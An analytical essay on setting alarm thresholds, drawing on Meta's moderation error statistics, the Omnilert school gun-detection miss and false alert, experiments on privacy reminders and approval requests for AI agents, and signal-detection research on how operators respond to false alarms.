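In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced changes meant to reduce wrongful removals, at the risk of missing more harmful posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. (The estimate leaves out large spam attacks.)

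Meta turned off some error-prone automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on user reports before acting. It kept searching for illegal and highly harmful content, and kept hiding some milder material, such as bullying, from teenagers. Different thresholds for different harms fit the rational rule, since a miss is worse when the content is more dangerous or the viewer more vulnerable.

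Meta reported that mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the company did not explain how it calculated this figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the total reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

A platform can also make fewer mistakes by removing less, as Social Media Today objected at the time. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, removals for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, and removals for hateful conduct from 7.4 million to 3.4 million. If the share of wrong removals had stayed the same, mistakes would have fallen by 35% and 54% respectively. These counts are global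 and span a full year, so they can't show how much of the US improvement came from removing less.

The share of removals that were correct is a better measure, because it doesn't improve automatically when a platform removes less. Meta calls this share enforcement precision, which is the PPV of a removal.

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (rough estimate for Meta's platforms) | 80–90% | 80–90% |
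| July–September 2025 | Over 90% | Over 87% |
| End of June 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

The last row comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of removals that were wrong has either roughly halved or hardly changed, depending on where in the 80–90% range the true figure for 2024 lay. Either way, false positives remain numerous. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's count for July to September 2025 as 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day. Precision figures can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

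Meta tracks misses by labelling samples of content to estimate prevalence, the share of what people view that breaks its rules. The table shows the figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
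| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence tripled over this period, but labelling changed, so the figures can't be read as a single trend. The increase in early 2025 is the clearest evidence of a trade-off, as Meta attributed it partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose that quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

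An average over all views is also a poor measure of how much harm each miss does. A threatening message that only its target reads counts as one view, the same as a crude joke that one person glimpses.

Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while precision stayed at about 91%. Meta credits large language models for the drop. Higher sensitivity would produce this pattern, but Meta had also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, so part of the drop may come from the change in measurement.

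### How appeals and reports expose errors

People whose posts Meta removes have a reason to complain, so appeals reveal many false flags. Meta reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025, but both numbers would fall if it removed fewer posts, even if its accuracy stayed the same. Appeals also undercount false flags. If Meta wrongly removes 100 people's posts, and 30 of them appeal and 20 succeed, it will count 20 mistakes.

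The company discovers a missed post only if someone sees it, recognises that it breaks the rules and reports it. Members of a group are unlikely to report a post they all approve of. Relying on user reports also exposes someone to the harmful post before the company acts, and that person may be its target.

Meta also uses language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless. This lets reviewers spend more time on likely violations. But if a user reports a harmful post and a model wrongly clears it, reviewers don't see the report that would have exposed the miss.

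Appeals work poorly when the truth is hard to establish. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through software that estimates whether AI wrote them. The software flags 80 of the 100 essays that AI wrote and 18 (2%) of the 900 that students wrote, so 18 of the 98 flagged students are innocent. A teacher can't settle the question by rereading the essay, so an innocent student may have to produce drafts or notes, which may not be convincing. The 20 students whose AI-written essays went undetected have no reason to come forward.

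The filters that AI companies use to block requests for dangerous help are also more likely to draw complaints about false alarms than about misses. A chemist who can't get an answer to a legitimate question may complain, but someone who obtains dangerous instructions won't. A developer that judged its filter mainly by complaints would therefore tend to loosen it, even if misses were doing more harm.

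### A missed gun and a false alert in schools

Two incidents involving Omnilert's gun-detection software show how false alarms and misses affect people who never see the alerts. The software, sold by a Virginia company, searches footage from existing security cameras for guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), company staff review detections above a set threshold before passing them to the school.

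On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed another student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert's gun-detection software gave no alert before the shooting. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the school district attributed the miss to the gunman's distance from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had installed the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the cafeteria camera was pointing elsewhere. The same camera later set off an alert when police officers drew their guns.

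For the students, this was a miss, because there was a gun and the system raised no alert. If Omnilert's account is right, though, the gun was never visible on camera, and a lower threshold would have made no difference. The hit rate of an installed system depends on its camera coverage as well as its software. If the software recognises 95% of the guns that appear on camera, but the cameras cover only a quarter of the places where a gun might appear, the system will detect about 24% of all guns. Even a correct alert may come too late. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that a hidden gun usually becomes visible only shortly before the shooter uses it.

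A student injured by the gunman sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company failed to adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the system. The complaint is essentially that people were led to rely on the absence of an alert as stronger evidence of safety than it was. No court has ruled on the claim.

The false alert occurred on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School near Baltimore, where a 16-year-old had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

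| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | District safety staff and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Simpson (2026) describes the students' legal complaint in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. According to the complaint, eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards four boys, then handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no weapon.

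The software wrongly flagged an image as showing a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers agreed with it. The district's staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but some people who had seen the alert missed the cancellation. According to the state's inspector general for education, whose findings were reported by the Baltimore Banner, fifteen people received the alert, and anyone who enlarged the picture on a phone could overlook the message cancelling it. The principal watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police.

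The district sent alerts to principals just to keep them informed. But each additional recipient might act on an alert that someone else has cancelled. Suppose each recipient has a one in 10,000 chance of acting on any given cancelled alert. With 15 recipients and 2,000 cancelled alerts, the district should expect about three such incidents. In nearby Charles County, only the security team receives alerts. Its director told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts".

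Matthews also cites the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the district required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 initial flags would have reached the district, and fewer than four would have needed police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but some of those showed replica guns or objects worth checking.

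The principal acted on this alert, although after so many unnecessary ones the cry-wolf effect would lead us to expect the next to be ignored. That is understandable when ignoring it might mean a school shooting. But as with automatic braking, a more harmful response needs stronger evidence. A 1% chance of a gun is enough to justify a second look at the image, but sending armed officers to confront teenagers requires more because it can itself get someone killed.

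After the false alert, the flagged student told The Baltimore Banner that he would stay indoors after practice. His grandfather later said that the boy was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped him. The grandfather suspects that race played a part, because the boy is Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and not at race or gender. But software that ignores race can still make more errors for some groups, and the people who respond to an alert can see who is in the picture. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would give better evidence.

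The four boys sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. They want a court to bar the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. A more accurate detector alone would not meet these demands, which concern what people do after an alert.

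Both districts kept the software. The Baltimore Banner reports that Baltimore County arranged retraining. Nashville put the software on more cameras and installed scanners that check students for weapons as they enter. The extra cameras should detect more guns, but with the same settings they will also produce more false alerts.

### Privacy reminders and approval requests

AI assistants that act on a user's behalf also need alarms, for example to warn the user before the assistant reveals something private. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 450 people use an assistant that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Each person first listed real information that they did not want the others to know. A second AI model checked the assistant's messages and displayed a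 reminder if a message seemed to contain sensitive information.

The model missed 61 of 377 disclosures. Among participants whose assistant had access to all their information, the 56 who experienced at least one missed reminder rated their trust in the assistant 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale than the 92 whose disclosures the model always caught (d = −0.42, about four-tenths of a standard deviation). The model gave only three needless reminders, each to a different person, so the experiment can't show whether needless reminders would have damaged trust more or less than missed ones.

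The evidence that misses reduced trust is tentative. The analysis was exploratory, and trust was the only one of six measures with a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). A standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The researchers also did not randomly assign misses. Someone whose assistant disclosed more secrets had more chances of a missed reminder and more reason to distrust the assistant. People with a missed reminder were no more likely than others to believe that the assistant had revealed something sensitive, so it is unclear how the miss itself would have lowered their trust.

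Zhang and colleagues then ran other models on the same 2,250 messages. The table shows three of them, with d′ calculated from the counts.

| Model | Disclosures missed | Needless reminders | Correct share of reminders | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (used in the experiment) | 61 | 3 | 99% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 27 | 93% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 106 | 78% | 3.7 |

The three models separated private messages from harmless ones about equally well, and differed mainly in how much evidence triggered a reminder. The best model depends partly on whether users would start to ignore reminders if a fifth were needless, which nobody tested.

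The experiment also varied whether users had to approve every message, had to approve only those the model flagged, or could only watch. When the assistant had full access, about half of its messages disclosed something private (377 of 750), so about half of the approval requests were justified when users had to approve every message, compared with 99% of requests that followed a flag. People with full-access assistants trusted them about half a point more if they had to approve only flagged messages. Across all levels of access, 68% of people in the flagged-only groups judged correctly whether the assistant had revealed private information, compared with 62% of those who approved everything. With about 150 people in each group, that difference is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that fewer requests made people more attentive.

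AI agents that write software raise the same problem when they ask permission to run commands or change files. If nearly all the requests are harmless, a user who approves them without reading will nearly always be right, and may miss the rare harmful one. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully should also approve about 99%. To tell careful users from careless ones, a developer could occasionally insert a harmful-looking test request that the agent can't carry out, much as airports insert fake threats into X-ray images, and count how many users approve it.

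## Setting the threshold when people react to errors

A designer who knows the base rate and the harm from each kind of error can calculate the best threshold for an alarm. The usual calculation assumes that operators act on every alarm. If they ignore some, they can catch more events with a higher threshold than with a lower one, even though the detector misses more.

### The standard rule

The standard rule for a detector has the same form as Douer and Meyer's rule for an operator with evidence of their own. The likelihood ratio is how probable a reading is with an event, divided by how probable it is without one, and the detector should sound the alarm when:

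likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)

Here p is the base rate, F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a miss. If one case in 100 contains an event and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/100, or 0.99. The threshold rises as events become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful.

The table compares two thresholds for a hypothetical detector with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. It covers 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain an event (a base rate of 0.01).

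| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.36 | 0.067 |
| Events detected | 95 | 69 |
| False alarms | 3,576 | 661 |
| PPV | 0.026 | 0.095 |
| Likelihood ratio at the threshold | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Threshold is optimal if M/F is | 360 | 36 |

The low threshold detects 26 more events than the high one but produces 2,915 more false alarms. If these were the only two options, the low threshold would be better whenever a miss did more than about 113 times as much harm as a false alarm.

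### Adding the operator's response

An event that sets off an alarm still does harm if nobody acts on the alarm. If operators have no other way to find events, then:

share of events caught = hit rate × response rate

The response rate is the share of true alarms that operators act on. If they act on all of them, the low threshold catches 95 events and the high one catches 69. Raising a threshold catches more events only if the response rate rises by a larger factor than the hit rate falls. Here, the response rate at the high threshold has to be more than about 1.38 times the rate at the low one (0.95/0.69).

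Suppose a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If operators answer every alarm, the total harm is about 4,600 units at the low threshold and 6,800 at the high one. If they answer only half the alarms at the low threshold and 90% at the high one, the harm rises to about 12,300 units at the low threshold and 8,100 at the high one, so the high threshold becomes the better choice.

Whether response rates would differ that much depends on the shape of the cry-wolf effect. The slope in Schuler's meta-analysis implies a difference of only about 5 percentage points, because the two PPVs are 7 points apart. If operators answered 60% of the high-threshold alarms and 55% of the low-threshold ones, the low threshold would still catch more events (52 compared with 41). With a 5-point gap, the high threshold catches more events only if operators answer fewer than about 19% of its alarms.

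A straight line may be the wrong model, though. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people shifted from fast to slow responses somewhere between a PPV of 0.25 and 0.39. Moving the threshold matters most when it takes the PPV across a point like that, and much less when operators would answer most of the alarms, or ignore most of them, at either setting.

The correction would be unnecessary if operators weighed the two errors as the designer does. Under the standard rule, an alarm sounds only when the probability of an event is at least F/(F + M), the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. A rational operator with the same values for F and M should therefore answer every alarm. Operators may leave some alarms unanswered because the interruptions fall on them while the harm from a miss falls on someone else, because they are too busy, or because they match their response rate to the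 PPV.

The 73% figure also assumes that operators never notice an event unaided and cannot check an alarm before acting. If they spot half of the events the detector misses and answer every high-threshold alarm, they will catch about 85 events. The low threshold will then do better unless operators answer fewer than about 86% of its alarms. If operators can check alarms, they need not ignore any true ones, and the thresholds differ mainly in how much checking they require.

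### Evidence that a higher threshold can reduce misses

In an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, sixty students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 30% of the containers were faulty, and they could not check the alarms. One group of 15 had an alarm with a low threshold and a PPV of 0.43. Another had an equally sensitive detector (d′ = 1.7) with a higher threshold and a PPV of 0.69. These figures imply that the low-threshold alarm detected about 29 of every 30 faulty containers and the high-threshold alarm about 22. Yet the students with the high-threshold alarm let the fewest faulty containers through.

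The scoring favoured this result because students lost two points for either kind of error, which gave them good reason to ignore an alarm that was wrong more often than right. With equal penalties, the standard rule would also have set a threshold at least as high as the higher of the two. The experiment shows that a human–machine team can miss fewer events when its detector misses more, but it does not show that this would happen if students lost 100 times as many points for a miss as for a false alarm.

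Hospital staff show a similar change in how they respond to alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers using default alarm limits with 15 using limits fitted to each patient's condition. With the fitted limits, there were fewer alarms and the care providers answered more of them. They may have answered more because the alarms were more informative or because they had more time for each one. Care providers who perceived a heavier workload tended to answer fewer alarms (r = −0.54).

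### Why 70% reliability is not a general standard

Designers sometimes look for a simpler rule, such as a minimum reliability. The best-known figure comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which combined 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. (Schuler puts the number of studies at 20, and other reviewers put it at 16.) Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened performance and zero otherwise. A line fitted to these scores against reliability crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

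Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a similar crossing point of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

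Even a precise accuracy figure would not show how differently the two errors affect performance. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time. Rein and colleagues calculated that, compared with no aid, the alarm-prone aid worsened performance by 2.2 and 2.4 standard deviations on two measures, while the miss-prone aid worsened it by 1.0 on one measure and improved it by 0.4 on the other.

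Overall reliability is especially misleading when events are rare. In the example with 10,000 cases, the low-threshold alarm is right 64% of the time and the high-threshold alarm 93%, but an alarm that never sounded would be right 99% of the time. The 70% rule would exclude the low-threshold alarm regardless of how bad a miss was, but not an alarm that never sounded.

Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a non-event. Rein and colleagues tested whether Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead, was accurate enough to show on the main radar display. Aircraft are in conflict if they come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. One set of tests also included pairs that came no closer than, say, 24 miles and 3,000 feet, which hardly any controller would worry about. The tool's reliability was above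 the confidence interval for the crossing point when the researchers counted every such pair for which it correctly gave no alert, and below the interval when they counted none of them.

PPV avoids this problem because it does not include correct silences, and Rein and colleagues suggest exploring it further. But they found no reliable relationship between the benefit of an aid and either its PPV or its hit rate. PPV does not count the events an aid misses and the hit rate does not count its false alarms, so neither can predict the combined effect of both errors across such different tasks.

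### Grading the alarm

An alerting system can use two thresholds instead of one, so that weak evidence sets off a warning and strong evidence sets off an alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this design, called the likelihood alarm, in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). Operators can respond to alarms at once and leave warnings until they have time.

Grading alerts as alarms or warnings shows the operator more of the detector's evidence but does not improve that evidence. If the designer in the example used both thresholds, the 730 alarms would contain 69 events and the 2,941 warnings would contain 26, or fewer than one in 100. An operator who ignored the warnings would do as well as with the high threshold alone, and one who answered everything would do as well as with the low threshold alone. The benefit of grading comes from being able to respond differently to alarms and warnings.

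Sorkin and colleagues found that a likelihood alarm improved performance on the monitored task when a second task, tracking a target, was difficult, but made no difference to the tracking. The study had only four participants, so it is better read as a demonstration than as a test.

The review of earlier work in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes mixed later results. In one of the favourable experiments it cites, 60 people ran the simulated chemical plant with either an ordinary alarm or a three-level one. Both systems flagged the same containers, but the three-level system gave a red alarm for only 16 in every 100, 14 of them faulty, and an amber warning for the other flagged containers. People with the three-level system trusted it more, complied more with its alarms and did better at both of their tasks. When the researchers allowed checking, people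 with the ordinary alarm got less of their other work done, but people with the three-level system did not.

The Berlin experiment was less encouraging. Besides the two ordinary alarms, it tested a three-level system and a four-level one.

| System | PPV of each alert, strongest first |
|---|---|
| Low threshold | 0.43 |
| High threshold | 0.69 |
| Three levels | 0.88, 0.29 |
| Four levels | 0.88, 0.50, 0.18 |

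Only the four-level system and the high-threshold alarm helped students tell faulty containers from sound ones better than the low-threshold alarm did. The high-threshold alarm still led to fewer misses than either graded system. A graded alarm gives people more information but also more chances to respond badly. Students with four levels could have matched the high-threshold alarm by responding to the top two levels and ignoring the third, because the top two covered the same containers as that alarm. Presumably they left some of the middle alerts unanswered, since those were right only half the time.

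Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third alert level in either of their experiments with student pilots. In the first, tracking error was higher with the three-level alert (282) than with the two-level one (265). In the second, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with three levels when the tracking was difficult. The levels may have been too similar. By the paper's counts, the strong alert had a PPV of 0.81 in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second, and the middle alert was right about half the time in both. The pilots could also see the traffic, so they learned little from a label that marked a case as doubtful when the aircraft on the screen were visibly close to the limit.

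AI systems often show a grade of this kind as a confidence label. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions with the help of an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the aid also labelled its advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students followed the advice less often when the label was "somewhat". They rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good, and the labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

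The paper also describes a study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which confidence information about icing conditions reduced over-reliance. Many of the pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. People seem to turn a graded signal back into a binary one, and their cut-off isn't necessarily the best one.

This problem persists even with a very good detector. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* summarises work in which people received a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of certainty from an aid with a d′ of 3. They combined this advice with their own judgement so inefficiently that they performed close to the level of the worst model used for comparison. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

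### Telling operators about the errors

If operators misjudge an alarm because they don't know how often it is wrong, telling them should help. Knocton and colleagues told half of their 70 participants what the false-alarm rate of the mine-detection aid would be in each block. These participants trusted the aid more, and when the false-alarm rate doubled, their willingness to report a mine stayed about the same, while that of the uninformed participants changed. But the informed participants were no better at telling mines from harmless objects, and at the higher false-alarm rate both groups were worse at this than they had been without the aid.

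The information given to participants was hard to use. In the script printed in the paper, participants are told to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of trials, but these were the rates for images without a mine. The rates across all images were 12% and 6%. The printed script also pairs the higher false-alarm rate with detecting fewer mines, although the aid detected more at that setting (45 of 50, compared with 39). This may be a misprint, but if participants heard it, they got the wrong idea of the trade-off. The PPV was 0.79 at the setting with more false alarms and 0.87 at the other, a much smaller difference than a doubled false-alarm rate suggests.

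Predictive values are easier to act on because they describe the decision the operator faces. Schuler reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues (2020), in which 60 students each received one of three descriptions of an aid. Students who knew its predictive values scored higher overall than students who knew its hit and correct-rejection rates. The table shows average scores in the second half of the session.

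| Information given | Aid right 74% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| PPV and NPV | 278 | 309 |
| Overall reliability | 265 | 297 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 256 | 285 |

The less reliable aid had a PPV of 0.54 and an NPV of 0.92. By the second half, 14 of the 20 students who knew both values were trusting nearly every silence without checking, and 11 were checking nearly every alarm. Only two of the 20 who had just the overall figure, which didn't distinguish alarms from silence, trusted silence to that extent.

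Schuler then tested whether predictive values were better than no information. Of 78 students, a third received no description of the aid, a third received its predictive values and a third received the same values as frequencies. Neither total scores nor compliance with alarms differed significantly between the groups. In the last quarter the average scores were 276, 280 and 284, a small difference given how much individuals varied.

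The uninformed students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could work out the aid's record. Disclosure did seem to help some students early on. In the first quarter, students who received frequencies trusted 48% of silences without checking, while those told nothing trusted 28%, although the difference over the whole session was not significant. Schuler had also taken the uninformed group's data from an earlier experiment, so the comparison is less secure than if all three groups had been run together.

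Disclosure may matter more at work, where operators rarely get such complete feedback, especially about cases where no alarm sounded. However, a published PPV is useful only while it is accurate. If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the PPV of the high-threshold alarm in the example falls from 0.095 to about 0.01, even though the detector hasn't changed.

### A second check before the alarm reaches a person

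A designer can also keep the low threshold and have a second automated system check each alarm before an operator hears it, as in Cazares's example of the cargo scanners. Suppose the second detector is as sensitive as the first (d′ = 2), makes errors independently of it, and passes on 90% of the true alarms.

| | Events reported to the operator | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold alone | 95 | 3,576 | 0.026 |
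| High threshold alone | 69 | 661 | 0.095 |
| Low threshold, then second detector | 85 or 86 | 845 | 0.092 |

The combination has nearly the same PPV as the high threshold but reports about 16 more events, because the second detector adds new evidence. If it examined the same reading again, the effect would be the same as raising the threshold. In real systems the evidence is only partly new, since a poor image or a faulty sensor can mislead both detectors. The second stage can remove alarms but not add them, so in the example it raises misses from 5 to about 14.

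Industrial plants use simpler filters. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes several that act before an alarm reaches anyone. Software can group alarms that usually occur together. In one case, this grouping showed that two main alarms would have been enough during a three-day flood of alarms. Software can also apply different thresholds during startup and normal operation. It can wait briefly before sounding an alarm, or require a reading to move well back into the safe range before the alarm resets, so that a value hovering near the limit does not set it off repeatedly.

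On helicopter flights, a method that traces related faults to their causes cut the number of alarms by 80%. That figure doesn't show how many useful alarms were lost. If 50 of 1,000 alarms are true and a filter removes 800 at random, it removes about 40 of the true ones and leaves the PPV at about 5%. Filters that wait before raising an alarm also give the operator less time to act, which may be harmless for a slow leak but unacceptable for an impending collision.

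### What to measure, and how checking changes the choice

Laboratory response rates vary too much between tasks for a designer to reuse one from another task, so the designer has to measure the people and the detector together.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Base rate | Count events in normal operation, including those discovered later |
| Hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds | Run the detector on cases with known answers |
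| Harm from a miss and from a needless response | Include harm to people other than the operator |
| Response rate to true alarms at each threshold | Stage events during ordinary work, once operators are used to the setting |
| Share of missed events that operators notice | Stage events while the alarm stays silent |
| Time a check takes, and how often it is right | Observe checks at normal workload |

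The response rate is the quantity designers are most likely to assume rather than measure. If operators answer about 70% of alarms, staging 50 alarms will estimate the rate to within about 13 percentage points. That is enough to reveal a severe cry-wolf effect but not to distinguish two similar thresholds. Designers also need to wait before measuring, because operators may keep answering a new alarm until they learn how often it is false.

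When checking is quick and conclusive, a low threshold is usually the better choice. In the example, the low threshold requires 2,941 more checks than the high one and finds 26 more events, or about 113 extra checks for each additional event. The extra checks take about 1.6 hours in total if each is a two-second look at an image, but about 98 hours if each is a two-minute walk to a patient's room.

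When checking takes a lot of time or effort, operators will check some alarms and skip others, so the order in which they see cases matters. Suppose they have time for 730 checks. If they pick at random from the low-threshold alarms, they will find about 19 events. If they check only the cases above the high threshold, they will find all 69 events that it detects. A list ranked by strength of evidence would let them find the same 69 and continue further down when they have more time. A second automated check is also most useful in this situation, provided that it uses different evidence.

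When checking is impossible, the operator can only act or not act. The designer then has to choose a threshold at which people will act, or else require or automate the response, as Manzey and colleagues recommend. Requiring or automating the response brings the response rate close to 100%, so the standard rule applies again, with F now including the full harm of every needless action. At the low threshold in the example, operators or machines would have to act in 37 of every 100 cases. At the high threshold, they would act in about seven of every 100 cases but miss 31 of every 100 events.
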